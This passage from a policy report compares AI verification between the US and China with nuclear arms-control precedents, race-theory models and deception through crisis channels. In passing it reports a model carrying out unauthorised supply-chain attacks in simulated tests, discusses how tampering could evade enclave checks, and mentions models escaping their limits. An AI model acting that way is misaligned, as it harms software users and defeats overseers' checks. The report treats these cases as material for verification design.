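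Governments might also want proof about a training run, for example that a company used no more computing power than it declared. Baker and colleagues describe a less demanding check, in which trusted computers repeat parts of the declared run and compare the results, while readings from instruments such as power meters help estimate whether the data centre did any undeclared work. They warn that a cheater could design code and data to evade the partial repeat. They also think states could probably get around checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress.

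### A box that answers yes or no

Arms control experts worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. They could check by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier solves this by keeping the measurement inside a closed device. The device compares the detector's readings with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and then shows a green or red light.

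The host has to trust that the box doesn't store or transmit the readings, and the inspector has to trust that the green light is correct. Each wants to examine the box after the other has handled it, but the host won't let anyone take away a device that has measured a warhead. One answer is to build several identical boxes, let the inspector choose some at random to take apart, and use the rest for measuring. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed prototypes from 1996 to 2002 but never used them for regular inspections. Britain and Norway later built one together, which showed that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them could share the design work.

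An AI version would report only whether a model had exceeded an agreed danger threshold. This would conceal the questions, the answers and the score, as long as nobody could keep changing the threshold. Otherwise a tester could ask whether the score was above 50, then above 75, and work out the exact score in a few rounds.

### Measuring a rival's nuclear explosion

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went beyond the laboratory and involved live nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States hadn't ratified it. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. The seismic evidence was ambiguous because the same explosion shakes the ground differently in different rock.

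The American government wanted to measure explosions on the spot, using a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses measure how fast it shortens, which reveals the explosion's power. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements from a distance. The two governments agreed to try both.

On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each host measured its own explosion too, so the teams could compare figures. The two governments also exchanged data on earlier tests to improve their seismic estimates.

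The cable could have revealed much more than the power of the explosion, because in the first instant a bomb sends out an electromagnetic pulse that carries information about its design. The verification rules that the two governments signed in 1990 therefore allowed the host to use a device that kept the visitors' equipment from recording the pulse. The treaty took effect that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

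Each government could learn from the other while sharing information of its own, which made the exchange easier to accept than one-sided access. They also agreed on one quantity that mattered and could block access to nearly everything else. AI testers have no unit equivalent to the kiloton, because a model's score on a hacking test depends on the tasks, the tools and the elicitation. The partners would have to settle those before they could agree on what to hide.

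### Sharing the locks for nuclear weapons

Sometimes a government can make a rival safer without testing any of the rival's systems. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. The United States developed these locks around 1960, partly because its weapons in Europe were lightly guarded. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for those weapons in 1962.

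In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its locks against unauthorised nuclear launch, because such a launch by the Soviets would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), say this was possible because both governments saw the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. The Soviet Union could then build its own locks using the idea.

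Sharing stalled when the locks became more complicated. Later versions were so integrated into the warhead that explaining them fully would have revealed how the warhead worked. In the early 1990s, the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The Bush administration had the same worry about Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

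Ding argues that sharing complex safety technology takes practical help as well as a description, and that scientists who already know each other are better able to give that help without revealing secrets. American and Russian weapons scientists had this kind of relationship. From 1994 to 2005 they worked side by side on storing and monitoring nuclear material, with security guidelines agreed in advance. A similar American-Chinese exchange began in 1994 but ended in 1999, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen warhead designs. RAND concludes that contact between experts now may determine whether cooperation is possible later.

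The closest AI equivalent of an early permissive action link would be a safety idea that fits in a few pages and doesn't make a model more capable. A rule that an agent must get two people's approval before it deletes data might qualify. A training method that makes a model obey its operators more reliably probably wouldn't, since it would also make the model more useful for an attack.

### The tests that matter most

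All of these designs work best when the tests involve the least sensitive information. Governments most want to know whether a rival's model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, but tests on those subjects are the hardest to protect. The questions themselves can be dangerous. Experts may also need to read the answers, because a pass mark doesn't show whether a plan for making a virus would work. Testing a hacking agent requires tools, a simulated network and many hours, and the most useful evidence is the log of what the agent did.

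Secrecy can also hide mistakes. If a sealed computer had released only the scores in the institutes' 2024 maths test, the three teams would have known that something was wrong but not what the problem was.

The model being tested may itself threaten the test. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that others would install. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model altered its surroundings, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But the chip takes those fingerprints as the software loads, so catching later changes would require further checks. On 1 October UK AISI described recent security improvements to its own tests of leading models and the work that remained. Since a specialised institute is still securing its own tests, a joint facility with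 a rival is unlikely to be ready soon.

AVERI's trial included questions about weapons and cyberattacks, so an enclave has already been used to test a commercial model with sensitive material. But the trial mainly checked how the model handled harmful requests, which is simpler than measuring how well an agent can hack. Testers can replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills, though the skills may not carry over. They could also practise on an older public model, with full logs open to both sides, until the method works well enough that they need only a yes-or-no result from the secret model.

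The nuclear precedent is the best evidence that rivals can test secret technology together. Working warheads were among the most closely guarded secrets in 1988, yet the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one exploding. But they had first spent years arguing about what to measure, and each side had its own experts who could check the equipment. American and Chinese testers could do the same preparatory work on public models now, without deciding yet whether they would ever test a secret one.

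## Whether knowing a rival's AI capabilities calms or intensifies a race

Each side in a joint test learns something about how good the other's models are, even if no technology leaks. A government that learns it is far ahead may decide it has time to be careful, while one that finds its rival close behind may skip safety work to stay in front. Researchers have studied this choice with simplified mathematical games, and their conclusions about whether openness helps depend heavily on what they assume about the race.

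### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

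A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing to its rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by a gap of D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − D. The follower's AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected score in points. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e) points. The follower will therefore stay behind if

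s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5, as does doubling the gap to 0.4 with enmity still at 0.8. If the teams are level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

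Enmity (e) can fall without the teams becoming friendlier, because it measures the harm of losing relative to the harm of a disaster. If both teams came to see a disaster as twice as bad as they had thought, e would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and the leader's safety would double.

### What secrecy changes

Armstrong and colleagues compare this open race with two others. In the first, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), so the weakest teams take the most risk. In the second, nobody knows even their own capability, and both teams choose μ/(2e). Safety levels are again capped at 1 in both races. The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas.

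| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but governments can't choose it because they already know a fair amount about their own companies. Their realistic choice is between the last two columns, each of which is safer in some rows. The abstract's claim that danger grows as teams learn more about each other is stronger than the paper's formulas support.

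The bottom row describes a race in which capability matters much more than cutting corners. When capabilities are private, only weak teams are reckless, so a reckless team can win only if both are weak. Making capabilities public leads two strong teams to take risks too if they are close in capability, which is more common than both being weak. In the top row, where enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, openness helps because a team that knows it is behind can see that catching up isn't worth the danger.

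### Races with an element of luck

In this game the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They keep the rest of the set-up, with two states, but let the state with the lower score win sometimes. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

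exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the game becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Disclosure lowers the risk when decisiveness is low. Cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so even two states that know they are level have little reason to be reckless. When decisiveness is high and the states are bitter rivals, disclosure raises the risk, because a state that sees a close competitor can win by being slightly less careful. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, disclosure becomes the more dangerous option when decisiveness (m) reaches 6, the level at which a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

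They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they had become secretive. If AI follows the same path, governments should share information about their capabilities early and stop later. Knowing when to stop is difficult because nobody can measure decisiveness directly.

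Both states may also be able to cause a disaster, which is more realistic for AI than a model where the only risk comes from a single test by the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

A wide gap doesn't always calm a race, either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology if it isn't very capable or if the rivalry is moderate. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, defined as AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. They find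 that the pressure to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps going in the hope of overtaking.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' positions in the race shaped their willingness to choose unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk didn't significantly predict those choices once the researchers accounted for position and the history of play. Government officials have far more at stake, but they also have to decide what to do when a rival pulls ahead.

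### Watching whether a rival slows down

In all these games, the information is about who is ahead. Information can also show whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down, and the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine this use in two papers. Both papers are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may apply to the United States and China.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each company advances at full speed until it stops for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger gets too high. If the news travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster, because a company that stops first falls behind while it waits for its rival to notice. Yet faster news can also do harm when the companies have only moderate trust in each other, because each is then more tempted to wait for the other to stop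 first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research improves at a fixed rate, and the danger starts when AI capabilities get ahead of it. The companies can agree to keep pace with safety research, each knowing that if it cheats, the other will start racing too. But new AI models stay hidden inside a company for a while, which gives a company that cheats a head start. If safety research moves at half the companies' full speed and AI models stay hidden for six months, the cheating company can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices.

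The more dangerous racing is, the longer models can stay hidden without undermining an agreement to hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that racing makes a company's profits grow at 40% a year and shrinks its rival's at 20%, that companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and that safety research again moves at half speed. If the risk from getting ahead of safety is under 10% a year, companies will race no matter how much they can see of each other's models. If it is 20% or more, they can hold back even if models stay hidden for years. Between those levels, restraint depends on how long models stay hidden. At a risk of 11%, it can last only if they stay hidden for no more than about six months, while at 15% the limit is about three years.

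Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the hidden period. A joint test before release would have some of the same effect if the owner submits its best model. But the benefit depends on an agreement to slow down, which the United States and China don't have.

Knowing a rival's progress could also lead a government to attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, both do, although mutual cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth. The contest becomes less stable when pre-emptive strikes are possible, but adding shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. In a game like this, a government might use a test showing that its rival is close to a breakthrough to decide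 when to strike.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The Cold War offers real cases to compare with the games. In the mid-1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers much faster than the United States. U.S. spy planes began flying over Soviet airfields in 1956 and found far fewer bombers than officials had expected.

A similar scare over missiles had larger consequences. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first such missile in 1958 and built more as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

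Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a case of private information making a race worse. The Americans believed they were well behind but couldn't check, so they took risks to catch up. In their view, the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its capabilities. It seems right that this would have eased American fears, but Khrushchev was bluffing to hide weakness, so he had a strong reason to avoid an honest disclosure that would have removed the advantage he wanted.

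The American build-up after 1961 also fits poorly with the idea that better information calms a race. The Americans now knew they were ahead by ten to one, yet by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. The Soviet Union was building too, and by then the American programme had factories, budgets and supporters that didn't depend on the original estimate.

The race for the atomic bomb followed the same pattern. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take up the work, said after the war that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. In both cases fear of a rival started a programme that continued even after the rival was known to be weak, so good information may do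 more to prevent a race than to end one.

### Sputnik

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shows how a visible success can speed up a rival. Before the Soviet launch in October 1957, each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress. President Eisenhower had neglected the American programme and made it a priority again after the launch. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. From 1964 to 1966 the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA.

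Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the space race as a race between close rivals with public capabilities, the combination their theory predicts will be dangerous. They classify the missile gap as a race with private capabilities and a large supposed lead. But the two overlapped. A modified Soviet intercontinental missile carried Sputnik into orbit in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the launch helped persuade Americans that the boast was true. It gave them accurate information about Soviet rockets but encouraged a false belief about how many the Soviet Union had. A joint AI test could mislead in the same way, by proving that a rival has one excellent model without showing how many copies it can run.

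Secrecy has sometimes prevented an arms race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without publicly testing one, and its neighbours didn't start programmes of their own. This is one of four cases Emery-Xu and colleagues use. Another is the many countries that have stayed out of the nuclear race because they know they are far behind. They chose the cases to illustrate the theory, so the good fit isn't much of a test. Also, the danger in the games is that the winner's own technology causes a disaster, while the missile and space races brought different dangers.

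### How far behind China is

Most estimates put Chinese AI models less than a year behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested the model in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. In October, Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the American lead at about six months in a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

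Other figures make the race look almost level. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages don't necessarily contradict the estimates in months, because a few percentage points may represent half a year of work if the leading models' scores are close together.

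The effect also depends on which capability is tested. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in one set of tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American institutes then jointly tested its hacking ability, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent leading models. That result would reassure a government worried about cyberattacks, though perhaps not for long. Earlier British tests, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), found that two other Chinese models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months before. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

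A lag in months is a poor measure of computing power, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how quickly it can train the next one. A country short of chips might match its rival's best model but be unable to deploy its own nearly as widely. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. Investment is sometimes used as a rough proxy for computing power. Caixin Global (2026) gives Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment in AI, but that figure excludes state spending, which matters a great deal in China.

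All the test results also come from models that outsiders can use. Companies on both sides may have better models that they haven't released, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than any published figure.

### What the estimates do to behaviour

American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead until Kimi K3 appeared, according to Axios. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter export controls that same week, saying that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The US government tightened its chip rules in November. News of a narrowing gap may not have caused this, because the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, when its lead looked safer.

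Armstrong and colleagues also leave out export controls as a response, because teams in their game can't change each other's capabilities. By their formula, a leader that widens the gap can be safer. But controls also cause resentment, which could raise enmity. If they doubled the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 and doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

But in September, two months after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the simpler games, a close race makes such restraint harder. These executives may have been more worried about the technology than about China, or they may have wanted credit for a slowdown they didn't expect to happen.

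Treasury Secretary Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. If he is right, a joint test that showed the two countries to be level might weaken China's interest in talking. But Chinese officials may instead want to talk because their companies are now close enough for China to negotiate as an equal. In May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the countries as "two leading AI powers".

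There is much less evidence about China. State media celebrate the narrowing gap, but it isn't publicly known how large Chinese leaders believe the gap is, how much computing power they think American companies have, or whether either belief affects the safety work they demand. Even for the United States, no study has traced a change in the estimated gap to a change in how carefully a company tested its models. All these games rely on that link, which remains an assumption for AI.

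The two governments could learn only a little from a joint test about who is ahead, since they can already test each other's released models. They might learn more about the danger. In the games, a government that comes to see a disaster as more likely or more harmful has a stronger reason to hold back, even in a close race. But a test showing that a model can break into a power grid reveals a weapon as well as a danger, and the two governments may draw different conclusions from it.

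## Deliberate deception through crisis channels

Over a crisis channel, a government has only its rival's word for what a model did, whereas in a joint test it can watch the model itself. Suppose Chinese officials find an American company's model inside a government network, and Washington sends a message that the model escaped from a test. The American government would send that message if it were innocent, but it might also send it if it had ordered the attack.

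### When a message is worth believing

Political scientists use the term cheap talk for messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender, whether true or false. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses a simple game to show why rivals often learn nothing from such messages. State A is deciding how much disputed territory to seize, but doesn't know how willing state B is to fight. Before A acts, B can announce what it would go to war over. If A seized less after a tough announcement, even a B unwilling to fight would make one. A therefore ignores whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

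Governments discount true warnings in the same way. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound tough whether or not it intended to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

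A costly signal is more convincing because a bluffer might not be willing to send it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money up front, for instance to mobilize troops, or they can tie their hands with a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking. But some costly signals, such as mobilizing troops, show resolve partly because they might start a war, and governments set up crisis channels to avoid that risk.

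Honesty can also benefit a state over time. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits Anne Sartori with the argument that states' need to protect their reputation in bargaining makes their threats more credible. A government caught bluffing will find it harder to convince its rivals next time, so it may tell the truth even when a lie would help now. Fearon accepts that reputation can work this way if similar situations come up often enough. Reputation works less well in a crisis so grave that leaders stop caring about the next one.

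### How far one message should lower suspicion

Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If it was an accident, they expect the responsible government to say so 90% of the time, since it will sometimes not know what happened. If it was deliberate, they expect the government to claim it was an accident 60% of the time, and otherwise to stay silent or deny any connection.

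Out of 1,000 such intrusions, 300 would be deliberate, and the attackers would report 180 of them as accidents. The other 700 would be real accidents, and the governments responsible would report 630 of them. Officials would therefore receive the message 810 times, and about 22% of those messages would be false. Receiving the message would lower the probability that an intrusion was deliberate from 30% to 22%, which is probably not enough to change what officials do.

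Now suppose that exposure would be likely and damaging, so that guilty governments report an accident only 10% of the time. False reports drop to 30, against the same 630 true ones, and the chance that a report is false falls to about 4.5%. A government that sends no accident report is now guilty 79% of the time, compared with 63% in the first case.

These rates are invented, and real officials would have to guess them. But whatever the rates, a claim of accident should lower suspicion only if guilty governments are less likely than innocent ones to make it. If guilty governments always claimed an accident, the claim would raise suspicion slightly, to 32%, because they would be more likely than innocent governments to make it.

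### False assurances about Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba while its officials assured the Americans that its arms shipments were defensive. Some of these assurances went through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington. Bolshakov often met Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the president's brother, and carried private messages between the Kennedys and Khrushchev.

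That summer Khrushchev met Bolshakov and gave him an oral message for the president. According to an editors' note to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), the Kennedys concluded that Moscow had used Bolshakov to mislead them. He had passed on assurances that Khrushchev would send no offensive weapons to Cuba and would do nothing disruptive before the American elections in November. The note doesn't show whether Bolshakov knew the assurance about weapons was false. In his memoir, quoted in Time, Robert Kennedy called the Soviet messages "one gigantic fabric of lies", but admitted that "we had also fooled ourselves".

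The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave Robert Kennedy a similar assurance in early September. Kennedy understood him to mean that any missiles, then or later, would have only enough range to defend the island. He told the president, who accepted this as the Soviet position and publicly staked his reputation on it.

Late on 23 October, the day after the president revealed the missiles on television, Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy to complain. Dobrynin described the visit in his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962). Kennedy asked Dobrynin whether Moscow had told him about the long-range missiles. Dobrynin asked why he should believe they existed. Kennedy took this to mean that Dobrynin hadn't known about them. Dobrynin would not say whether he had, and replied that what his government told him was its own business.

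Dobrynin also asked why the president hadn't used their confidential channel before acting. Kennedy saw no point in using it, since the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told the president the same falsehood in person. The false assurances had made the channel useless to the Americans just when both sides needed it.

### Two deceptions in one meeting

Gromyko had met President Kennedy on 18 October. Reading from a prepared text, he said that Soviet specialists were training Cubans to use only defensive weapons, and he stressed the word "defensive", according to the JFK Library's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962). Gromyko knew about the missiles, as the historian Raymond Garthoff notes in an introduction to Soviet documents published alongside Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*.

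Kennedy also knew about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he did not tell Gromyko. He told him that American policy rested on the Soviet description of the weapons as defensive. *Telegram from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko to the CC CPSU* (Gromyko, 1962) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk repeated the point later that day.

The American deception worked better than the Soviet one. On 19 October, Gromyko reported that an American military adventure against Cuba was "almost inconceivable" and that the situation was completely satisfactory. Three days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Kennedy's silence gave him time to prepare, but it also left Soviet leaders badly underestimating the danger.

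### Scali and Feklisov

At lunch on 26 October, John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, met Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's Washington station. By Scali's account, Feklisov was frightened and proposed a deal in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Scali reported the proposal to the State Department, and Rusk regarded it as the first concrete Soviet offer.

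Feklisov told Moscow nearly the opposite. In his cable, it was Scali who was frightened and who wondered aloud whether Castro might offer to remove the missiles in return for an American guarantee. That evening Scali told Feklisov that he had authority from the highest level to pursue the idea, and Feklisov repeatedly asked him to confirm this. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Intelligence Report on Meeting with Scali and American Proposal* (1962) confirms that Feklisov then reported the idea to Moscow as an American proposal. Each government now had a report that the other had made the offer.

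Fursenko and Naftali, who worked from KGB files, conclude that the Soviet leadership hadn't authorized any proposal. They think both men probably fell back on a formula that the UN Secretary-General, among others, had been suggesting. Feklisov's cable reached Moscow almost 17 hours after the lunch began, then sat for four hours in the KGB chairman's office. By the time the foreign ministry received it, Khrushchev had sent Kennedy a new letter also demanding that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

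Kennedy believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, who knew nothing about the talks. The Americans used the supposed offer to interpret Khrushchev's vaguer private letter of 26 October. Perhaps neither man meant to deceive anyone. The mistake did little harm, and may have helped by making a settlement look closer than it was. But if Feklisov had made a threat instead, the White House might have given it the same weight.

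### How a secret channel helped end the crisis

On 27 October, Cuban or Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. That evening the president sent his brother Robert to see Dobrynin. According to Robert Kennedy's own record of the talk, which the National Security Archive holds, he warned that American planes would keep flying and would shoot back if fired on. He promised that the United States wouldn't invade Cuba, and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. The next day Khrushchev publicly agreed to withdraw his missiles.

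Some accounts trace the missile trade to a conversation between Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov on 23 October, but The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) rejects that story. The channel through Dobrynin is better documented, and he had himself passed on a false assurance seven weeks earlier.

The two sides could believe each other in October partly because each could now see what the other was doing. American planes could photograph Soviet crews dismantling the missiles, and Soviet leaders could see American forces gathering for an invasion. The promise about Turkey was harder to check. Dobrynin's report, also at the National Security Archive, confirms that when he delivered a draft letter putting the promise in writing, Robert Kennedy insisted that he take it back. President Kennedy misled three of his predecessors about the trade, according to the National Security Archive's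 *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. He evidently feared exposure, which probably made the promise more credible, since Khrushchev could have revealed the trade if Kennedy had broken his word.

### The hotline and the invasion of Afghanistan

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis so that their leaders could communicate directly and officially, without wondering whether a reporter or a spy really spoke for the other government. But the hotline couldn't make the leaders honest. In December 1979, Brezhnev used it to tell Carter that the Afghan government had invited in the Soviet troops, who had just killed that government's leader.

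On 27 December 1979, just after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, Moscow told the American ambassador that the Afghan leadership had asked for them. President Jimmy Carter rejected this claim over the hotline the next day. He told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that Soviet forces had overthrown the Afghan government and installed one that executed the former president, according to the text reproduced in *Carter protests Soviet invasion of Afghanistan* (UPI, 1979).

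Brezhnev answered within about a day. His reply, which the Politburo approved, is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979). He insisted that the Afghan government had asked for troops repeatedly for almost two years, most recently on 26 December. He called Carter's doubts "strange" and promised to withdraw the troops once the reasons for the request had gone. He didn't mention that Soviet troops had overthrown the government that made the requests and killed its president. That omission made the reply deceptive, even if every request was genuine.

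Carter did not believe Brezhnev's answer. According to Simon and Simon in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, he noted in the margin that the leaders who had supposedly asked for help "were assassinated". He then called the answer false on television, although leaders were supposed to keep hotline messages private.

Carter had also misused the hotline. In September he told Brezhnev that his concern about a Soviet brigade in Cuba was "genuine and deep". Simon and Simon find that he didn't hold this view in private. The brigade had been there since 1962, and his advisers had told him that the problem was an American intelligence oversight. Brezhnev complained to the Politburo about a story the Americans had "dreamed up". By December neither leader had much of a reputation for honesty to lose with the other, and Sartori's argument offers least hope in that situation.

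### Lying about an AI incident

Bolshakov and Brezhnev made claims about weapons and troops, which the other side could photograph. An AI incident leaves mostly digital traces, and a model can do things that nobody ordered, which makes several kinds of lies possible.

A government could attack deliberately and blame a rogue model. The excuse is believable because real models have escaped their limits, as in the Australian case of June 2026, and it becomes more believable as accidents become more common. If only 10% of intrusions were deliberate, instead of 30%, a recipient of the same weak message from the earlier example would put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 7%. An attacker could then pass off its intrusions as accidents, at least until its rivals noticed how often those supposed accidents reached targets useful to it.

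A government could also stay silent about a real incident to avoid embarrassment or to hide what its models can do. Silence is a clear breach only if both sides have agreed which incidents they must report, and the United States and China haven't published a definition of those incidents. A government could also follow Gromyko's approach, for example by reporting that a model had sent unauthorized requests to a foreign server but leaving out that it had copied the server's files.

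The person who delivers the message may not know that it is false. Soviet leaders may have kept Dobrynin in the dark, and an AI company could do the same to its own government. A company whose staff had misused a model would have good reason to report that the model acted alone. Officials might then pass on the lie in complete sincerity, so judging their honesty wouldn't help the receiver. (Honest mistakes about what a model did are a separate problem.)

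The attacker may be a third party. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes a fictional group that attacks two nuclear-armed states and makes each believe the other is responsible. One state then strikes the other, which sees the strike as unprovoked. With AI, a third country could run a Chinese model on rented American computers, or an American model on rented Chinese ones, and leave evidence for investigators to find. The accused government would deny responsibility, but so would a guilty one. A crisis channel would still let the accused government point out the forgery quickly and offer evidence.

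### Forged voices and messages

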